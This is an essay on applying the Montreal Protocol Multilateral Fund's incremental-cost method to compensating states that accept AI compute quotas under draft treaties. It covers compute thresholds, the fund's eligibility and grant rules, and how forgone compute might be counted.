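# Paying States to Forgo AI Compute: The Montreal Protocol's Incremental-Cost Method Applied

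## What the proposal is and where it comes from

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which nearly every country agreed to stop producing and using the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. Since 2023 several researchers have drafted treaties that would limit AI compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A state that joined such a treaty might have to accept a compute quota, a ceiling on the AI compute it may hold or use, and that ceiling might be well below what the state could have reached by itself. Would the other parties then owe that state anything, and could they use the Multilateral Fund's method to calculate how much?

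No government has set up such a fund for compute, and the AI agreements are also still only proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and noted that they rely on devices, such as meters built into chips, that do not yet work well enough for a treaty. Anyone who wants to calculate what to pay states for restraint therefore has to take the method from the Montreal Protocol and the compute limits from draft AI agreements.

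### AI compute and how a treaty would limit it

Compute consists of chips in data centres, running on electricity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. All three uses draw on the same chips, so a state that gives up a chip loses whichever use it would have chosen, and an inspector cannot tell from the hardware which use that would have been.

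Compute is usually measured against the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. An accelerator-year is one AI chip, counted as equivalent to an H100, available for one year. Forgone compute is the difference between the compute a state would have had without the agreement and its quota. For example, a hypothetical state that would have had 50,000 H100s and accepts a quota of 20,000 forgoes 30,000 accelerator-years every year. Inspectors can try to check the 20,000, but the 50,000 is a guess because it depends on what would have happened without the agreement.

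Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limiting compute to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until people know how to do it safely. They would rather limit models by their capabilities, but developers cannot reliably predict those before training, so they use the amount of computation as a stand-in that inspectors can measure. The hardware also suits a treaty because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips and few companies can produce them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them.

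Compute is an imperfect proxy for AI capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, which is why their draft restricts research as well as chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says that a limit on training compute would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained within the limit.

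Most drafts set their limits in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. A limit can apply to the total FLOP in one training run, or to the speed of the hardware in FLOP per second, which in effect limits how many chips someone may combine. The total depends on both the hardware's speed and how long it runs. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Running at half their theoretical speed in eight-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring starts under the draft, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts.

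Other proposals set different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only four set a threshold. The rest deal mainly with verification and don't specify a number. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In the table, "regulated" means that the activity needs a licence or monitoring. The chip counts in brackets are converted from speeds at 989 trillion operations per second for each H100, its half-precision rating. They are illustrative and would change if a treaty used a different precision.

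| Proposal | Training run banned above (FLOP) | Training run regulated above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Speed regulated above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s) |

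The proposed bans on training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference that matters to anyone trying to price the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The strictest ban would have ruled that model out, while the loosest would have allowed one trained with more than three hundred times as many operations. The thresholds also change from draft to draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set the ban at 10²⁴, a thousandth of the figure in *A Narrow Path* two years later. Scher and colleagues call their own figures guesses that need further study.

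None of these thresholds limits a country's total compute, which is a problem for the idea of compensation. Scher and colleagues come closest, since their treaty's governing council, at first just the United States and China, could cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. But under their draft a member may keep the chips it has, buy more, and run existing models on them under inspection. Its main loss is the right to train larger models and to do the research that would improve them. A national compute quota is therefore an extra assumption, and a payment per forgone chip would leave much of what members lose under this draft uncompensated.

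### How the ozone treaty came to pay

The parties adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* explains that the treaty cuts the production and use of ozone-depleting substances in steps, with different timetables for developed and developing countries. Developing countries that use little of these substances get later deadlines under Article 5, so they are called "Article 5 parties".

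According to the blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), China and India were sceptical even with the extra time. Both were industrialising fast, and their people wanted refrigerators and air conditioning. They pointed out that wealthy countries had done almost all of the damage, and a demand to forgo technologies their competitors had already used looked like a way of keeping them poor.

China and India had not yet joined the Montreal Protocol when its parties met in London in June 1990 and adopted the London Amendment. The amendment rewrote Article 10 to create a financial mechanism that would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance for Article 5 parties. The Multilateral Fund followed in 1991 to pay for investment projects, technical guidance and training. China joined the treaty that year, and India joined in 1992.

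The dates fit the common account that two large countries refused to sign the Montreal Protocol until they were paid. *Lessons from Ozone* credits the fund with the largest effect, but the timing doesn't show how much the money mattered, because the treaty introduced trade sanctions against countries that stayed out at the same time as it offered the money.

The Chinese and Indian complaint applies only partly to compute. Rich countries had already damaged the ozone layer, whereas the catastrophe that the AI drafts are meant to prevent lies in the future, so it is harder to say that any country owes others for harm it has done. The objection to being told to forgo a technology that competitors already have applies almost unchanged. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) makes a related call for coordinated management of computing power and chips to promote equitable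 access, and it cites the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a model for AI negotiations.

### What a payment could be for

Four ideas from economics keep turning up in arguments about compensation, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A side payment is money or another benefit given to a state so that it accepts an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the owners in a block of flats want a lift and need everyone's consent. The ground-floor owner will never use it, so the others offer to repaint her hallway. They base the offer on what she will accept, without having to work out what the lift costs her.

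Incremental cost is the difference between what something costs and what the alternative would have cost. If a family's boiler breaks and the law requires them to buy a $9,000 heat pump instead of a $3,000 boiler, the incremental cost of the law is $6,000, because the family would have spent $3,000 anyway. The ozone fund pays "agreed" incremental costs, meaning those its governing body accepts.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best thing given up. A shopkeeper who closes for a day of jury service may spend only her bus fare, but she also loses the day's profit.

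Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when you know more. For example, a couple might pay a non-refundable $500 to hold a house for a month while one of them waits to hear about a job in the town. If the job falls through, they lose the $500, but paying it may still have been a good decision.

The incremental-cost method suited refrigerators because a factory that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals could buy a different gas and new equipment, and document the expense with invoices. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), cite the switch from chlorofluorocarbons to safer hydrofluorocarbons as an example of what a treaty can do. (The fund now helps countries give up hydrofluorocarbons as well.) Compute has no such replacement, because nobody sells another kind of chip that would train the same powerful model without the danger.

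The heat-pump calculation gives a plainly wrong answer when applied to chips. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of one H100 at about $31,000. A state that would have bought 10,000 of them, but buys none under its quota, saves about $310 million, plus what it would have spent on electricity and buildings. If only spending counts, its incremental cost is negative and it should pay the other states. But the state wanted the chips because it expected them to be worth more than they cost, in profits, research, or military strength it could draw on later. Its losses are opportunity cost and option value, which don't appear as spending.

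### What the AI drafts say about compensation

Existing proposals say very little about paying states to forgo compute, and the most detailed, by Scher and colleagues, has no provision for it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country through their influence alone. They add benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if those fail. Members may own and make AI chips, and Scher and colleagues presume that nobody will sell chips to outsiders. They call the right to make and hold chips without a protective response from other states a "positive incentive to join". Much of the reward for joining is therefore avoiding protective responses, which under the draft can go as far as military strikes on data centres.

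The text mentions payments, but only from governments to owners in their own countries. Governments could buy chips from individuals and companies, subsidise electricity for those who move their chips into monitored buildings, and pay a reduced price for broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. The commentary notes that if the United States seized chips by eminent domain, the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners. An American company that lost its chips to the treaty could therefore have a legal claim, while a country that gave up the same chips would have none. A country that left the treaty would have to hand over or disable its large clusters, and the draft specifies no payment for that either. The authors cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for restricting private industry through domestic law, but make no use of its fund.

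They write that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armies, will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. They leave the terms to negotiation. Those terms would be the natural place for a side payment, and a fund could be added there without changing the rest of the draft.

Miotti's 2023 treaty offers even less on this point. Under one article, the parties collaborate in good faith so that the benefits of safe AI reach the whole world, but no article compensates a state for its losses. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of earlier proposals by Scholefield and colleagues (2025), describes similar inducements. Villalobos and Maas suggest market access and benefit sharing. Trager and colleagues would certify states that meet international standards and have certified states restrict trade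 in AI products with uncertified ones. Benefit sharing can be worth money, but it differs from compensation because a state's share need not depend on what it gave up.

The taxonomy by Koopmanschap and Barten lists dozens of policies from its eight proposals, and none is a payment to a state. This is weak evidence, because the taxonomy covers only technical enforcement, not legal or commercial matters.

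Some of the literature limits the loss by making restrictions temporary. Finke observes that broad restrictions give up benefits as well as risks, and that most proposals therefore plan for an end. In Plan A, a 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan summarises, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. But during the pause, each country's main reward is that its rival has stopped too. That may be enough for two leading powers that fear each other's progress. A third country with modest ambitions and no lead to protect gains much less, apart from whatever it gets from a safer world.

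The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to offering a funding stream. It proposes auctioning permits for frontier AI and spending the proceeds on audits, model evaluation and other safety work in countries that lack them. Those countries would receive the money because they need the capacity, regardless of how much compute they had given up.

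### Funds that pay for more compute

Several existing plans for international AI finance would help poorer countries get compute, whereas this proposal would pay states to forgo it. The two are easy to confuse because both can be called an "AI fund" and both move money from rich countries to poor ones.

The fullest study, from Oxford, is *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), which examines how low- and lower-middle-income countries can pay for their own compute, data and algorithms. In its scheme, grants and sovereign loans first pay for basic infrastructure, such as a national data centre, because private investors see little return in it. Private capital comes in as the systems mature. To get money, a country writes an investment case, which independent experts and a board with balanced representation review. The first round of funding runs for about 12 months,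 and more follows if the results are good.

Parts of this look a lot like the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, including regular replenishment by donors and money released in stages. But that fund is not among the nine that the Oxford study compares, which include the Green Climate Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi. The omission makes sense, because the Multilateral Fund paid countries to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, while the study is about helping countries build up AI capacity. The study describes its design principles as hypotheses, since there is not yet systematic evidence on which ways of financing AI are effective in poor countries.

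There is political interest in this kind of fund. Velasco and colleagues report that the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on financing set out a Global Fund for AI, and that leaders at a summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund for research, startups, infrastructure and governance. A compute treaty could coexist with either fund by helping a country build up to its quota and paying it not to exceed that quota.

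The two payments would conflict, though. Suppose donors had planned to finance 5,000 H100s for a country that then accepts a quota of 3,000. The country can ask to be paid for forgoing 2,000 accelerator-years each year, but the donors can reply that they were going to buy those chips. Before anyone worked out a price, a treaty would have to settle whether "the compute a state would have had" includes gifts, and so whether the 2,000 count.

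## How the Multilateral Fund decides what to pay

Whether a planned gift counts towards a state's loss is a question of eligibility. The Multilateral Fund has been writing eligibility rules since 1991 and has covered three families of chemicals, starting with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Many factories replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, or with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage it but do warm the climate. In 2016 the treaty's parties agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs as well. They asked the Executive Committee, which sets the fund's rules and approves its payments, to write cost guidelines within two years, but the committee took eight years.

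The Committee adopted the HFC guidelines in December 2024 as decision 95/86, and UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) describes them. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.) For a factory that uses HFCs to make something else, such as refrigerators, the calculation comes down to a short formula:

*payment = eligible capital cost + time-limited operating cost − savings − ineligible shares*

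The Fund normally caps the payment at the cost-effectiveness threshold, in dollars per kilogram, multiplied by the kilograms of annual HFC use that the factory gives up.

### Which factories and which kilograms count

A factory can get money only for capacity it had before a cut-off date. The date is 1 January 2020 for most developing countries, and 1 January 2024 for ten countries with later deadlines, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Without a cut-off, a company could build an HFC production line to get paid for converting it.

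Cut-off dates can be negotiated, though. In 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol wanted developing countries to give up HCFCs sooner than those countries had promised. *Decision XIX/6* promised enough money to cover "all agreed incremental costs" of the faster timetable, and in the same paragraph told the Executive Committee to change its eligibility rules on plants built after 1995 and on second conversions.

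A second conversion happens when a company that has already switched chemicals has to switch again. Under the HFC guidelines, a company that moved from CFCs to HFCs with the fund's money can claim on the same terms as one that has never had a grant. A company that adopted strongly warming HFCs after the Kigali agreement can also claim, if it did so under a plan the Committee had already approved. It would have been hard for the fund to refuse these claims, because it had helped to pay for the chemicals that the treaty then restricted. A fund under a compute treaty that lowered its quotas every few years would face similar claims, and could pay for the same data centre more than once.

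The treaty counts each country's cuts from a baseline. For HFCs, the baseline is a country's average HFC use over three years plus 65 percent of its older HCFC baseline, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the treaty's own group of technical experts. Suppose a country used HFCs equivalent to 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and had an HCFC baseline of 4 million. Its HFC baseline would be 12.6 million, about a quarter more than it was using. The extra is there because factories that give up HCFCs may need HFCs for a while, but it leaves a lot of room for HFC use to grow. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complains in a 2026 briefing that 82 percent of the national HFC plans so far let consumption rise until at least 2029.

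The parties also tend to choose baseline years that are still in the future. The 2007 decision on HCFCs used 2009 and 2010, and the 2016 agreement on HFCs used 2020 to 2022 for most developing countries. A government that expected its allowance to depend on its consumption therefore had several years to consume more.

A high baseline makes compliance easier for a country, but it can also reduce the money the country gets. China's HFC production in 2024 was 70 percent of its baseline and India's was 78 percent. Neither has to cut production to meet its targets up to 2029, so the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel budgets only $2 million for the two countries' HFC production in 2027–2029, all of it for preparing plans.

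For consumption, the fund keeps a figure separate from the treaty baseline, called the starting point, which is the tonnage for which a country can request money. Each time the Committee approves a project, it subtracts the tonnes the project covers so that the fund doesn't pay for them twice. The Committee had not agreed how to set the HFC starting point when it adopted the guidelines, and it plans to consider the level at its last meeting of 2029. By then, most developing countries will already have been required to make their first cut, of 10 percent.

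### From a factory's costs to a grant

Under the guidelines, capital costs include new equipment, patents and royalties, research to adapt a new gas to local conditions, and the safety measures needed because many of the replacements are flammable or toxic.

Operating cost is what the factory pays afterwards, for instance for more expensive components. The fund covers it only for a limited period. The HFC guidelines set standard amounts per kilogram but let the Committee decide how long the period lasts. It can be long when the purpose of the project is to fund operating costs. Argentina and Mexico each have a plant that produces HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste from making an HCFC. The fund pays Argentina $1.40 and Mexico $3.28 in operating costs for each kilogram destroyed, up to a fixed total, in instalments that run to 2030.

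Savings reduce the grant. If the new gas is cheaper or the new line uses less of it, the company saves money for years, and under the fund's rules the Committee should take those savings into account case by case.

Some of the remaining cost may be ineligible, such as costs for capacity built after the cut-off date or for chemicals that a very hot country uses under a temporary exemption. The fund has also traditionally excluded the share of a project that belongs to owners from developed countries, because the grant would otherwise benefit companies based in donor countries. UNEP's account of the HFC guidelines mentions ownership only in the rules for small firms, where a company loses the more generous rates if a multinational owns any part of it. The example below assumes the traditional exclusion.

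Finally, the Committee compares the result with the threshold. These are the current figures for larger factories, meaning those that use more than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year in refrigeration and air conditioning, or more than 20 tonnes in foam.

| Sector | Threshold ($ per kg) | Operating cost within it ($ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigeration | 13.76 | 5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 16.50 | 5.50 |
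| Residential air conditioning | 13.60 | 7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioning | 15.00 | 7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | 9.00 | 5.20 |
| Industrial and transport refrigeration, and all other sectors | Case by case | Case by case |

A hypothetical factory makes display fridges for shops. It opened in 2015 and uses 40 tonnes of HFCs a year, and its managers want to switch to propane. A foreign company owns 10 percent of it. The rates per kilogram below are real, and the other numbers are invented.

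| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital cost: charging machines, gas detectors, ventilation, a storage tank, training | $620,000 |
| Operating cost: 40,000 kg × $5.50 | + $220,000 |
| Savings: resale of the old machines | − $40,000 |
| Subtotal | $800,000 |
| Foreign owner's 10 percent | − $80,000 |
| Eligible cost | $720,000 |
| Ceiling: 40,000 kg × $16.50 | $660,000 |
| Grant | $660,000 |

The owners have to pay the other $140,000. They may have to pay more later, because the operating allowance is fixed at $220,000. If propane fridges cost the factory an extra $110,000 a year to make, the allowance will run out after two years. The order of the steps also affects the grant, which would be $594,000 if the Committee applied the ceiling before deducting the foreign owner's share.

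Small firms can get more per kilogram because the cost of a charging machine does not fall in proportion to the factory's size. The threshold rises by 32 percent for refrigeration and air-conditioning firms that use 15 tonnes or less, and by 40 percent for foam firms that use 20 tonnes or less. As a result, a commercial fridge maker that uses 15 tonnes can get up to $326,700, while one that uses 16 tonnes can get at most $264,000. The Committee seems to have expected some firms to game these limits, because it counts the HFCs used by the whole company rather than by the line being converted, and it refuses small-firm status to any company that makes more than 40,000 units a year.

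Refrigerator repair has no factory to convert, and the fund makes little attempt to add up its costs. A country that uses little HFC in repair work gets a standard sum towards its first 10 percent cut, to pay for things like training technicians and customs officers. The sum ranges from $135,000, for a country that uses less than 15 tonnes a year, to $360,000, for one that uses between 300 and 360. That is $135 per kilogram of annual use cut for a country that uses 10 tonnes, and about $10 for one that uses 350. Countries that cut 10 percent from their actual past use, instead of from the more generous baseline, get a fifth more.

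### Who approves the payment

The Executive Committee makes the final decision. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, seven of its members come from developing countries that qualify for support and seven from the other parties. An agency such as the World Bank or the UN Development Programme prepares the project with the government and brings it to the Committee. The agency charges a fee on top of the grant, such as the 7 percent the fund added for the projects in Argentina and Mexico. The fund pays for large plans in instalments, called tranches, that depend on agreed conditions.

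The Committee usually approves less than the thresholds allow. In 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated the cost of finishing the phase-out of HCFC use in the 25 countries that could still claim money for it. The total was $373 million at the fund's past rates of payment and $508 million at the thresholds in the guidelines.

Some countries that formally qualify for funding get none. Seven developing countries produced HCFCs over the past decade, but the panel budgets for closing production only in China in 2027–2029. South Korea still counts as a developing country under the treaty, but the Committee has urged it not to ask for money. Venezuela has promised to ban production by 2027 on the understanding that it will receive no further funding. India's production plan was removed from the fund's budget after Committee members asked for this. Cost calculations would not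 explain these outcomes, which suggest that the Committee also considers whether a country needs the money and is keeping its promises.

### Idle capacity on the list of costs

The formula depends on an older document that establishes which costs count, UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, which the parties adopted in 1992. It groups these costs under supplying substitutes, using chemicals in manufacturing, and end use. Most entries involve buying or changing something, such as converting a plant, retraining staff, importing substitutes, or replacing equipment before it wears out.

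One entry covers costs "arising from premature retirement or enforced idleness" of productive capacity, meaning a plant that could have kept running but has to stop. This is the closest the fund's rules come to paying for forgone compute, because a quota that forces a data centre to switch off its chips also idles working capacity.

The entry is narrow, however. It covers only capacity "previously used" to produce a controlled substance, so a planned plant doesn't count. The owner must not have replaced that capacity with capacity to make a substitute, and the Committee may set a cut-off date. Suppose the hypothetical state from the previous section, which would have had 50,000 H100s and accepts a quota of 20,000, owns 28,000 when it signs. An entry like this one could cover the 8,000 it has to switch off. The state would get nothing for the 22,000 it would have bought later, which make up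 almost three quarters of what it gives up.

The entry also applies only to plants that produce the substance. A refrigerator factory uses HFCs but doesn't make them, so it claims under other headings. The drafters of a compute treaty would first have to decide what corresponds to the controlled substance. If it is the chip, the producers are companies like TSMC, data centres are only users, and most of the payments for idleness would go to Taiwan. If it is computation, data centres are the producers, and most of the payments would go to whichever states own large ones.

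Even for the 8,000 chips, the entry doesn't specify which costs arise from idleness. The narrowest reading covers only the money the owner has spent and can no longer recover. If an H100 costs $31,000 and loses its value evenly over four years, it is worth $15,500 after two years, and 8,000 two-year-old chips are worth $124 million. A broader reading would add the profit the chips would have earned in their remaining two years, which might be much more.

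The Executive Committee can also decide whether to pay for a cost that is not on the list, if someone has "identified and quantified" it. A fund for compute could use a similar clause to consider lost research or lost military strength, but someone would have to quantify those losses first.

### Paying for plants to close

The fund has applied the idea behind that entry mainly to chemical producers. There may be no sensible way to convert a plant that makes CFCs, and its owner may have to shut it down. The owner then loses mostly future income, so invoices are little help in working out the payment.

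In June 1999 Business Standard (1999), an Indian newspaper, reported that the question of how much India's CFC producers should get had "finally been settled" at $82 million. According to *A case of myopia?*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, $80 million of this was to compensate four companies for cutting production from 18,000 tonnes in the previous year to zero by 2010. The magazine called the deal a windfall for the producers, who could keep selling CFCs in shrinking amounts for about a decade while they collected the money.

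The $82 million comes to about $4.56 per kilogram of that year's output. The fund's secretariat later put the cost of its CFC closures lower, at between $2.88 and $3.86 per kilogram. At $3.86, $82 million would pay for about 21,200 tonnes. The Committee probably paid for more tonnes than India was making by then, which would fit the magazine's description of a windfall.

China also closed its CFC plants with the fund's support. The World Bank (2013), which managed the work, reported that China shut its capacity to make CFCs and halons, another group of ozone-depleting chemicals, nearly three years ahead of schedule. Closing the CFC plants contributed directly to worldwide compliance with the treaty (World Bank, 2014).

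The largest deal came in April 2013, when the fund offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production for controlled uses by 2030. (UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) rounded this to $380 million.) At the time, China made 92 percent of the HCFCs produced in developing countries. The first stage was worth $95 million over four years. China agreed that later payments would depend on checks of its progress, and that the fund would deduct any interest China earned on the money.

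China agreed to retire idle production lines as well as working ones, a term of the deal that matters for compute. Paying to close an idle line makes sense because a company can restart it, and has more reason to do so as quotas shrink and prices rise. The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) warned that illegal production could follow if supply fell too far below demand. During the first stage, China cut its output by 58,864 tonnes and closed almost 110,000 tonnes of annual capacity, some of it idle. By paying to close idle capacity, the fund was buying out the ability to produce later, which is close to paying for option value. It paid only for existing lines, which an inspector could visit and see dismantled.

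China also promised that plants receiving money would not switch to making HCFCs as feedstock, the raw material for other products such as Teflon. The treaty does not control feedstock because making those products uses up the chemical. Without that promise, a company could have taken the money for closing a line and then kept it running to sell feedstock. The problem would be worse with chips, because the same chip can switch between a permitted use and a banned one in minutes. A fund that paid a state to give up training runs would have to decide whether the state may keep the hardware and earn money from other uses, and, if so, how much to deduct from the payment.

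### Whether the fund counts lost profits

In principle, the Multilateral Fund pays for lost profit. Its guidelines for HFC producers list "lost profit due to the shutdown/closure of production facilities and production reduction" among the eligible costs, along with compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling the plant. The fund therefore accepts that a company that closes a plant loses future income as well as money it has already spent. This helps the case for applying the fund's method to compute, where lost income would be a large part of any claim.

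However, the guidelines don't set a method for calculating the profit. UNEP's account of them includes no period over which to count it, no rule for estimating future prices and no discount rate. The Committee will consider each country's claim separately once the country has officially reported its production. When the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel needed a figure for planning, it noted how little information there was and used rates from the HCFC deals, which were $0.86 per kilogram for China and $1.50 for India and North Korea.

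China paid its HCFC producers in much the same way. The government signed contracts with companies that gave up part of their production quota or closed capacity, and it paid them a set rate per kilogram as they reached agreed milestones. In the first stage it signed nine contracts for closures, and twelve companies agreed to produce less. The rate was the same whether or not a company was profitable.

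A flat rate can be far from a plant's lost profit. A plant that produces 10,000 tonnes a year would get $8.6 million at $0.86 per kilogram. That is more than eight years of profit if the plant earns ten cents per kilogram, but less than two years if it earns fifty. The owner knows the plant's profit, but the Committee may not. A flat rate at least gives the owner no reason to exaggerate that profit, and it leads the least profitable plants to volunteer first, which keeps down the total cost to the economy.

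The rates have also fallen over time. The secretariat's average for closing CFC plants was $3.45 per kilogram. China's HCFC deal as a whole came to $0.86 per kilogram, and its second stage to $0.30. Some of the fall probably reflects harder bargaining by the donors. HCFCs may have been less profitable to make than CFCs, but a tenfold difference in profits seems unlikely.

The price also depends on the unit of measurement. China's deal is worth about $0.89 per kilogram if $385 million is divided by the 434,297 tonnes of its baseline production. But the Chinese government expected the closures to prevent more than 4.3 million tonnes of production by 2030, which lowers the figure to about nine cents per kilogram. Pricing AI compute in accelerator-years raises a similar problem, because $10,000 for a chip that a state gives up permanently sounds much larger than the same payment spread over the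 years the state would have used it.

### "Full" costs and "agreed" costs

Article 10 requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", so it covers only the costs that are agreed, though people often talk as if it paid the full cost. The study *Financing environmental policies in the South* has "Full Incremental Costs" in its subtitle, although its summary uses the treaty's wording. The 1992 climate convention later combined the two terms in the phrase "agreed full incremental costs", which does little to settle how much must be paid.

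If the fund paid full costs, it would owe a developing country everything the country lost by complying. This would include the part of a factory's costs above the threshold, operating costs after the transition period, and profits from plants that companies built after the cut-off date or never built. It would also include the higher prices consumers pay for refrigerators, and lost exports. The phrase "loss of export revenues" appears in the indicative list only as something to avoid when choosing how to convert a plant, not as a cost the fund pays.

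The case for full payment is the fairness argument that China and India made before they joined. Donors could answer that a promise to pay everything has no upper limit, and that the people who know a factory's costs best stand to gain by overstating them. A list of accepted costs with fixed rates makes the bill more predictable and leaves less to argue about in each case.

The idea of negotiating the sum came from an organisation in New Delhi as well as from the donors. Before the parties met in London in 1990, Development Alternatives prepared a paper for one of their working groups, suggesting that the parties debate the estimated costs and agree on which were "legitimate claims" for extra finance. Economists, including Markandya (1990) in *The Costs to Developing Countries*, were also trying to estimate the total cost to the developing world of joining the treaty. The parties could have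 written such a total into the treaty, but they instead promised to pay whatever costs they later agreed on.

This makes it very important who has to agree. If donors controlled the Executive Committee, the agreed costs would be little more than whatever donors offered. *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls the equal voting power of developing countries "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries. Equal voting power gives recipients a say in what counts as a cost, although they still depend on donors for the money. An AI fund on the same pattern would need such a committee, but the United States and China might be reluctant to join one in which states with very little compute could block their proposals.

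The fund can pay well below the full cost. The World Bank's 2018 plan estimated that China's next round of cuts in HCFC production would cost about $304 million. The fund was to pay $194 million, and the companies receiving compensation were to cover the other $110 million, or 36 percent. With the associated share of technical support and management, China's request to the fund came to $210 million. The Committee has since approved $67 million on top of the original $95 million, and the final stage has a budget of about $47 million. The packages may not match exactly, but on these figures China will receive about $209 million, a little over half of the $385 million ceiling.

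The sums can also be too high, as they probably were for India's four CFC producers. India and China both accepted these deals, so a state may well settle for a payment that doesn't match its loss, particularly when staying outside the treaty would bring trade sanctions. But the sums are poor evidence of what either country lost. The figure of $0.86 per kilogram for China's HCFC production came from a negotiation and doesn't measure what that production was worth to China. A price per accelerator-year agreed in the same way would be equally poor evidence of a state's loss.

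## How much compute a state has given up

To calculate a payment, a fund would multiply a price per accelerator-year by the number of accelerator-years a state has given up. The two sides could disagree about that number by a factor of ten even before they negotiated the price. The Multilateral Fund's steps for counting kilograms suggest a rough order for counting accelerator-years. The right-hand column of the table is an illustration and does not come from the fund or any of the AI drafts.

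| Step | Ozone fund | Possible counterpart for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Kilograms of a chemical | Accelerator-years, with a fixed conversion into H100s for each type of chip |
| Baseline | Mostly past use | Chips installed on a past date, plus growth at a standard rate |
| Eligible owner | Traditionally not owners from developed countries | Chips in the country, except those of companies from paying states |
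| Cut-off date | For HFCs, several years before the rules | Shortly before the talks became public |
| Substitute | Another chemical, which the fund helps to pay for | Compute rented abroad, which the fund deducts |
| Idle capacity | Plants that have to stop production | Working chips that the state has to switch off |

### What to count

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute suits regulation partly because it is easy to measure, report and verify. That holds for chips in a building, but an inspector could measure at least four different things there, and a limit on each means something different after a few years of technical progress.

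The chip is the simplest unit, but a poor one, because computing power per chip can rise quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in its *AI chips* dataset that shipments of Google's TPU AI chips grew by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average TPU went from about 2.1 H100s to 2.5 in three months. A state with a quota of 100,000 chips, all of them H100s, could replace them with these TPUs and have two and a half times the compute within its quota. It would probably have to buy newer chips anyway, since the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

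Counting operations per second, for example in H100-equivalents, corrects for this. But running AI agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. For every operation per second, the world's chips could therefore do about 77 percent more agent work than a year earlier. A state that modernised its chips under a fixed quota of operations per second would get some of that improvement without exceeding the quota.

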